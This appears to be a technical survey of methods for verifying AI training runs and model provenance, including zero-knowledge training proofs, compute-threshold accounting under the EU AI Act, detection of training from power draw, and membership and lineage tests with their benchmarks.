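| Total extra cost of training, Llama 3.1 405B | about 2–10% | estimated |
| Proof of one full training step at that size | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | estimated |
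| All 10,610 suggested challenges | about $326,000 | estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | estimated |

Determinism slowed training by 1.6 per cent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with sequences of 8,192, so the slowdown may be greater with even longer sequences. The eight GPUs also shared the work in a way that is easy to make deterministic. Larger runs often also split each layer's calculations among the GPUs in a machine. When the work is split this way, the best deterministic setting that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found reduced communication speed by 64 per cent. They propose special software to avoid this loss but have not yet built it.

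The estimate for hashing is also optimistic. A simpler version of the software adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which could raise the total to 11.5 per cent. The cost of the proofs matters less. It depends on an assumed proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit may be too high, but even at ten times the estimated price, the challenges would cost only about 3 per cent of a $100 million training budget. A larger risk is that one of the untested parts does not work.

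### What the blueprint leaves open

The blueprint covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts. These models compute the routing as they run, so the record would have to include it. The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training text. A verifier would have to check that text and how the trainer scored it.

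The protocol does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres, and the tap cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all these gaps can be closed by adding to the protocol, without redesigning it. They argue that verification has to start with pre-training because every later version of a model builds on it. But a record that ends with pre-training does not cover the undeclared fine-tuning step in the newspaper example.

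They have published thirteen open problems that outsiders can work on separately. Each comes with a specific question, and several have a measurable target.

| Area | Open problems | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | faster checks of rounded arithmetic; fewer equations per operation; a proof of the gradient calculation | a proof for a model with at least a million parameters whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit |
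| Repeatable training | deterministic attention; rounding rules for each type of chip | less than 5% slowdown with sequences of at least 8,000 tokens |
| Recording devices | an open network tap; matching traffic to calculations; traffic inside a machine; telling chip errors from cheating | hashing at 400 gigabits per second or more |
| Extensions and software | mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; several data centres; a converter for training code | a converter that reports unsupported operations instead of skipping them |

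The proof of the gradient calculation is the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. It is also one of the more accessible, since a million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. In June 2026, before *zkLLMPoT* appeared, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved this calculation for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Elsewhere they made the broader claim that nobody had proved it for a million-parameter model, which conflicts with their own description of zkDL.

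Other researchers had already begun work on some of these problems. A scheduling method called DASH makes deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) have studied proofs that tolerate small errors, which might make a shortcut like Freivalds' usable again. Yang and colleagues have reconstructed the order in which NVIDIA's software adds numbers, which could help with the rounding rules.

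Telling chip errors from cheating may be the hardest problem to solve with better engineering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 unnoticed chip errors in an honest run of ten million GPU-hours. If verifiers accept all such errors, a trainer can disguise deliberate changes as errors, but if they accept none, honest trainers will fail the check.

### Trusted data centres, inspections and special chips

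*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a secret run without a cryptographic proof, by replaying parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. The trainer would bring its data and weights there, and the verifier would repeat selected steps. This needs no equations for the chip's arithmetic, and it could in principle also cover mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. The difficulty is building a data centre that two rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

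Inspectors could start much sooner by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would locate the hardware without showing what it computes. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this restriction would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the code. They concede that most of the approaches they survey need years of research, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

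A third approach is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, but their estimate covers more work, including designing, manufacturing and certifying a new chip and installing it across whole clusters. Purpose-built chips would also leave verification dependent on a few manufacturers.

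Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each layer is meant to expose violations by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

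The layers are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues say that analysing the taps' recordings requires small trusted computing clusters, and they expect the sensor layer to need them too. A flaw in the clusters' design could therefore weaken both layers. The zero-knowledge blueprint also needs a trustworthy tap, but it does not require the trainer to take its weights anywhere else.

Verifiers also have to account for the remaining chips to rule out a second, secret run, so even a perfect cryptographic protocol would need inspectors or sensors as well.

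### From the trained model to its answers

Even if every step of a run is verified, a provider can still serve its users another model, a swap that Aguirre and Millet describe. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights and later produces a zero-knowledge proof that an answer came from that model. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

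Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Producing proofs took about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally.

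To avoid rounding, FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. This version sometimes ranks a different next token highest than the original does, as Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Of 192 answers generated in the usual way, none matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every step. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or rely on a looser check, which does not establish how the text was generated.

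By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token. The researchers also tested proofs for every token in the answer and found no measurable difference in speed. In *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, Solberg (2026) adds that FlashProve does not check the random choice of words that most chatbots use, and that a shortened answer still passes. The Sable system checks both the random choice and where the answer ends. For 4,096 tokens, it takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

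In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary floating-point software. This would remove the need for a whole-number version, but the full proof with a reported time used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song has not yet completed the argument that the tested version keeps the weights secret.

FlashProve is not ready for everyday use. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use the software in its products. According to Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026), nobody maintains the code and the project accepts no contributions, though its open licence lets others develop their own version. FlashProve also produces the proof after the answer, so a user may act on a false answer before discovering the problem.

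A user also has to get the model's commitment from someone other than the provider, as Ticong points out. A verified training record could supply one, but it would be a commitment to the weights as trained, and FlashProve currently starts from a commitment to a converted version. If the model is open and the conversion software is public and deterministic, anyone can check the conversion by repeating it. The trainer of a secret model would need another zero-knowledge proof to show that the converted weights came from the verified run.

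## Shared methods for measuring training compute

Some rules depend on only one number from a secret training run, the amount of computing it used. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) operations. Each operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. The developer estimates this total and must notify the European Commission if a model passes the threshold. It then has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

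Without a common method, two developers could carry out identical runs and report numbers on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate a model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

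The first formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D the number of tokens in training. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

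6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or nearly four times the EU threshold.

This formula is for dense models. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ with all the parameters, but 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, with only those used for each token. The smaller figure is much closer to the computation the chips performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses this difficulty with complex architectures and the need for a standard method.

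The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chips' peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed they reach on average. Meta reported using up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and 30.84 million GPU-hours for the same model. That would be about 78 days, or 6.78 million seconds, if all the chips ran throughout. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 41 per cent, the result is

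16,384 × 6.78 million × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵

This is 19 per cent more than the first estimate. The GPU-hours probably include time lost to crashes and restarts, while the utilisation covers only periods when training was running normally. An outsider who didn't know the utilisation might assume 50 per cent, as the European Commission does in its examples, and would get 5.5 × 10²⁵, or 45 per cent more than the first estimate.

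One of those examples suggests the gap can be far larger. The Commission estimates from GPU-hours that an unnamed model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either the chips ran at much less than half their peak speed, or the hours covered work that the first formula leaves out. A verifier who has both sets of figures should calculate both estimates and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

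### What counts as training

The formulas do not specify which computing to include in the total. The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing used to generate all 100. If it builds on existing weights, it also has to count the computing used to produce them.

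Developers may leave out:

- tests of the model;
- research that helped only through what people learned from it;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation);
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Developers must give an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and must document their method and assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. Close to the threshold, the margin matters more than any of the rules about what to count. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations can meet the accuracy requirement even if the true figure is 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold.

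The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes rules similar to the Commission's. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so its members have an interest in how much compute is counted. Like the Commission's rules, the brief's accept both formulas and count every operation equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. They allow simplifications, such as ignoring some of a model's smaller components, that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. This allowance is narrower than the Commission's because it does not cover uncertainty about the inputs.

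Both leave out recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when computing the gradient. If they repeat the whole prediction, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six, so the chips do a third more work. A developer using the hardware formula therefore needs a utilisation figure that excludes the repeated work. Otherwise, this difference alone can exceed the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

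The Forum also excludes the compute used on discarded versions of a model, because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. A developer that trains a model with 100 random seeds and keeps the best could therefore leave out the other 99 runs, even though choosing among them may well have improved the result. If a developer makes several variants of one model that exceed a threshold, the Forum would have it report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The brief has no rule for synthetic data.

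### One model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It uses a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, to write 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and includes the best tenth of that text in the training data. Writing text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, since there is no gradient to compute. The developer also abandons one training run and uses nothing from it. The figures for fine-tuning and the abandoned run are made up.

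| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the synthetic text | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Abandoned run | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 12.5 × 10²⁴ |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 10.5 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold. If the developer counted only the tenth of the synthetic text that it kept, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Publishing the synthetic text would also bring the total below the threshold, to 8.9 × 10²⁴, without changing the model. Neither set of rules requires developers to count the abandoned run, but counting it would put the model above the threshold even without the synthetic text.

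These choices mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute that regulations often fail to count.

The count also affects companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company generally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations by the first formula and 1.5 × 10²⁵ by the second. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit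 for a model with systemic risk is a third of the threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same modification could therefore exceed the limit only because the original developer kept its figures secret.

A better method would not settle whether 10²⁵ is still a sensible threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

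### Checking the total from outside

Both formulas use the developer's own figures. Unless the developer can prove the total compute cryptographically, an outsider has to start from something they can observe, such as the number of chips in a building.

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and a verifier confirms the entries, for example by replaying some of the work. The verifier then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, they use 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm 6.5 million of these, the remaining 700,000 are enough for about 10²⁴ operations at 41 per cent utilisation. That is a tenth of the EU threshold, so the same gap every month would be enough to reach the threshold in ten months.

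Power meters could provide an independent estimate of how much work the chips did, but two programs can draw similar power while performing very different numbers of useful operations. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an open problem how to determine the highest utilisation a given program can achieve on a given cluster and how much power it would use at that level.

It would help if the verifier could at least tell from the chips' power use whether they were training a model or doing other work, such as answering users' questions (inference). Researchers have treated this as a classification problem, which requires power recordings from chips running known workloads.

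*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) is an early public collection of monitoring logs from a computing cluster at MIT. The logs cover each job's CPU and GPU use, as well as memory use, file system activity and physical measurements. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) added a set of AI training jobs labelled by hand with the type of neural network in each. It also reported baseline results from standard classification methods.

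The challenge was meant to help data centres run more efficiently, and it doesn't transfer well to verification. All the labelled jobs are training jobs, so a program that learns from them can tell one kind of network from another but has no labelled examples of inference to compare with training. The logs also come from the cluster's own software, so an operator could falsify them more easily than readings from a meter that someone else had installed and sealed.

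### Recognising training by its power use

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe outside the chip to measure the current supplied to a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

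Training was easiest to recognise by the optimizer's weight update at the end of each step, which inference lacks. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, so a meter could be much slower than the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. They also recorded 680 traces in which they used four strategies to disguise training as inference.

A large data centre would need thousands of such probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead analyses the whole building's power use. In most large runs, all the chips work on the same step and then wait for each other, so the total power rises and falls with each step. The length of the steps drifts a little, which makes this pattern harder to detect. The paper tracks the drift with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through a series of noisy readings, and two readings a second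 are enough.

In simulations where the operator claimed to be running only inference and did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That was close to the best result any test could achieve on the same data.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work per step so much that no regular pattern remained. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases. The chips stay as busy as before, but the model learns less from the same amount of work. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same training error. At that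 rate, a hidden run that would normally take 10²⁵ operations would take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10²⁵, and the operator would also have to keep the extra chip-hours off the register.

These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's 2024 assessment that classifying a state's chip use from power readings would probably be difficult. They thought temporary access to the code might make it feasible, because the verifier could then record correctly labelled examples on the operator's own machines. The new evidence does not refute their view, since it comes from a single chip and simulated data centres, and a government could look for ways to hide beyond the eight studied.

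The method also works only if the operator has declared something other than training. If a developer has permission to train a small model and secretly trains a different one, the verifier already expects to find the rhythm in the power supply. Reinforcement learning causes another problem because the model spends much of its time writing answers, which is the same work as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

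Network traffic might help with some of these cases. At two bytes per weight, the gradients for one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, while the text of a long answer takes up a few kilobytes. However, inference on large models also produces a lot of traffic between neighbouring chips, so the verifier has to know which connections to watch. Confirming from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

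### Recordings of disguised training

Comparing such detectors requires shared recordings in which some operators cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a collection of current measurements from H200 GPUs that includes training hidden in declared inference. These measurements are closer to what a verifier would face than the MIT data, but they cover individual chips rather than the power use of a frontier data centre. Kimpson and colleagues' detection rates for data centres of that scale are based on simulation.

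A recording from a real cluster would show whether cooling systems, crashes and dozens of unrelated jobs mask the training rhythm seen in simulation. The operator might refuse to publish it, because the length of a training step could help competitors estimate the model's size. An independent laboratory could instead rent a few thousand chips for a week, have one team hide training runs among ordinary work, and withhold some of the recordings to test new detectors.

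## Benchmarks for tests on the finished model

Many published models come with no training record. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models named no parent model. If the trainer kept no record or won't share one, a verifier has to work from the weights or the model's answers.

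A finished model retains traces of its training. Membership tests check for traces of particular data, lineage tests for traces of another model, and tampering tests for signs of a backdoor. The results are statistical, so a verifier needs to know how often each test is wrong, and can only find out by trying it on models whose history is already known.

### Traces of recent training data

A model usually predicts its training text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Good predictions on a single document are weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because some text is easy to predict anyway. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to the data from its latest training steps, so they compare checkpoints to get a clearer signal.

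This test needs the saved checkpoints and the data the trainer claims to have used, so it suits a verifier who receives a training record but can't replay much of the training. The verifier measures the model's prediction error on a declared document and on validation documents, which the trainer kept out of training. Suppose that at one checkpoint the error is 3.20 on the average validation document and 3.15 on the declared document, a gap of 0.05. At the next checkpoint the errors are 3.18 and 2.98, a gap of 0.20. The gap grew by 0.15, which suggests that the model was trained on the declared document between the two checkpoints. If the trainer had made up the second checkpoint, the gap probably wouldn't have jumped.

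In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, the average lead was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a document, and then faded. Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The verifier can use the same measurements to put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. It first finds the value below which the jumps of a tenth of the validation documents fall. Documents used in training should rarely fall below this value, but about a tenth of skipped documents will, because they behave like validation documents. If 4 per cent of the declared documents fall below it, the trainer can have skipped at most about 40 per cent. On GPT-2, a verifier could use this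 calculation to distinguish honest stretches of training from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data. Testing 1 per cent of the documents in every stretch takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training itself.

The test can also reveal when a trainer has joined the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data used in the second run's early steps, because the model after the join shows no trace of the data it was supposedly trained on just before.

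Liu and Sharma found that this test can miss undeclared data, because a verifier can't check for documents they don't know about. But a large addition moves the weights further than expected. Choi and colleagues saw a suspicious spike when they added 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent more as computer code. They acknowledge that the method misses small additions.

### Traces of the data's order

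Choi and colleagues also make the trainer derive the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document then reshuffles all the data, so a trainer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

Language models retain later training examples better than earlier ones, so the order of the training data also leaves a trace in the finished model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether a suspect model derives from a particular original. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing is still faintly visible beneath newer writing.

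The original model's developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of its training passages, then checks whether passages later in the training order tend to be more probable. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model is unrelated, any such tendency is due to chance. The developer can then calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a tendency at least this strong. The p-value is valid whatever the data contains, even if both models were trained on the same documents, because an unrelated model was not trained on them in this order.

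The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 16 per cent, which is not statistically significant. With a million passages, the p-value falls to less than one in a billion billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. For 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The other four were all derivatives of the smallest Pythia model tested, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. For all 12 OLMo derivatives, the p-value was below one in 10,000. The test also works on a model behind an interface that returns text without probabilities.

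Sometimes the developer has only text that the suspect model may have written. One version of the test then needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. A second version needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the end of the original training with the data in a different order. In small experiments, the second version stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the model on a number of documents equal to 1 per cent of those in its original training data.

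All these versions require the ordered training data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest a company could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

The method has already contradicted a published provenance claim. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study training. According to its documentation, the developers removed duplicate documents from the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the model was trained on the version with duplicates. This could have been an honest mistake, such as loading the wrong dataset.

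### How early membership benchmarks misled researchers

To score a membership test, researchers need documents that a model was trained on (members) and documents it wasn't (non-members). When the training data was secret, they had to guess which documents were which. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of any model trained between those dates could have included the first group but not the second.

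These groups can be told apart without a model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a program that extracts the dates from a page and calls the page a member if none is later than 2022. With false alarms on 5 per cent of non-members, this program found 52.3 per cent of members, a simple classifier that looked only at which words appear found 94.7 per cent, and the best published test that used a model found 43.2 per cent.

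They found the same problem in all eight benchmarks they examined. The table shows the five benchmarks for which they compared the share of members found at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Benchmark | False alarms allowed | Best published test | Test that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI, captioned images | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
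| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Even a one-month gap matters. Papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a file label for a conference with a March deadline.

These results show that we can't determine from the scores whether the published tests picked up any information from the models. Other research that relied on the same benchmarks has the same problem, including a study of how watermarks affect membership tests.

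Newer benchmarks have the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined. LAION-MI was the exception. Das and colleagues did find differences in LAION-MI, but they looked for the few captions that can be identified as members or non-members, for example because they contain a Russian letter. *FiMMIA* used average scores, which can be similar for two groups even if their unusual cases differ.

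Setting aside a random part of the data before training avoids the problem, because members and non-members then differ only by chance and a program that ignores the model can do no better than guess. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, because it comes with a separate test set.

Fully open runs are a good source of such test material because outsiders can see what went into them. Besides Pythia and OLMo, they include Stanford's Marin project and the Swiss Apertus models. But publishing the data is not enough. Dolma, one of the OLMo datasets, has no designated test set, so a researcher who wants non-members has to find them elsewhere, and these may again differ from the members in date. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares members with one another, using their random order in training instead of a random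 split between members and non-members.

A benchmark's known answers need checking too. A membership benchmark that relied on the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped would have marked some right answers as wrong. Certificates made during training could prevent such errors by recording the batches as the trainer uses them.

### Recognising a copied model by its weights

Lineage tests on weights rely on the order of a model's hidden units, which depends on the random weights at the start of training. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, small calculations whose results the next layer combines. Their order is arbitrary, since swapping units 3 and 7 together with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason for two models that start from different random weights to develop similar units in the same places, but a fine-tuned copy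 keeps its parent's order.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models are related. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. If the models are related, unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. With four units, unrelated models would match perfectly once in 24 cases. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, even a partial match is practically impossible by chance.

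The test was run on 21 public models that have the same architecture as Llama-7B and documented origins. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format. It linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma's developers had continued training from Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the original amount. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. Amber, an unrelated model, made word predictions closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, although CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2.

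An opponent can defeat this test by rearranging the units after copying the model. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test, which uses the fact that each unit in many modern models computes two numbers and multiplies them. They conjecture that any rearrangement that preserves the model's answers has to move both numbers together. The test matches the units of the two models by the first number, then by the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works for models with different architectures, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

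The second test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, so its benchmark results matter more. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data with different starting weights and a different data order. At the last of four checkpoints, the test's output for this pair was 0.027. The common threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag the pair as related, along with about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs. A much stricter threshold would still detect the related pairs in this benchmark, because their outputs are practically zero.

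To imitate an opponent, they took a Llama 2 derivative and replaced one layer at a time with a wider layer trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected the link to Llama 2 in all 32 cases. They describe this opponent as only "somewhat strong".

### The Cisco kit and its benchmark

In April 2026 the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, free software that compares two models or searches for a model's likely parent among about 150 known base models. It first compares their architectures and other published details. If these don't settle the matter, it examines the weights in five ways:

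- how the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, lie in relation to one another;
- how the sizes of the embeddings vary, which reflects how often each word occurred in training;
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- how closely individual weights agree, which for unrelated models is almost not at all.

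The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It ignores similarities between tokenizers, the rules for dividing text into tokens, because unrelated developers often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, including difficult cases such as independent copies of a popular architecture. The kit misjudged four pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1 per cent and a recall of 94.6 per cent, which implies three missed relationships and one false alarm. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four. This is a good explanation for the missed relationships, but it doesn't explain the false alarm well.

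Cisco built the kit and also chose the pairs, and the fingerprints it published are a reference collection with no separate test set. An independent group would need to assemble new pairs to test whether the 0.70 limit works equally well on models Cisco did not consider.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Cisco, later applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Models don't have passports*. NVIDIA built some of these models on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. For each one, the researchers looked at its 15 nearest neighbours, meaning the most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9 per cent of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen, 11.9 per cent for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and none for those built on Llama. Qwen's share of the whole catalogue was 12 per cent. The pattern fits NVIDIA's documentation,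 but it is an average over many models and too weak to show where any one of them came from. The paper treats similarity as evidence of lineage, not proof, since shared data or a shared teacher model can also produce it.

Benchmarks also differ in which models they count as related. The definition Cisco uses includes a formally distilled model as a descendant of the model it imitates. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent because the two models started from different random weights. The same test result for the pair could therefore be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

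### False accusations

A lineage test started a public dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the results for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They add that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

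Their own tool, modelDNA, is designed above all to avoid false accusations. It reports a relationship only if it estimates the probability at 90 per cent or more, and calls anything between 50 and 90 per cent inconclusive. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions so that models can be compared.

Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, LineageBench, tests a tool that checks the parent named on a model's Hugging Face page. The benchmark needed a separate source for the correct parents, so they chose 15 models whose parents appear in the publishing organisation's technical reports or release notes. They compared each model with eight possible parents, and 13 of the 120 pairs were related. The tool found all 13 and raised no false alarms.

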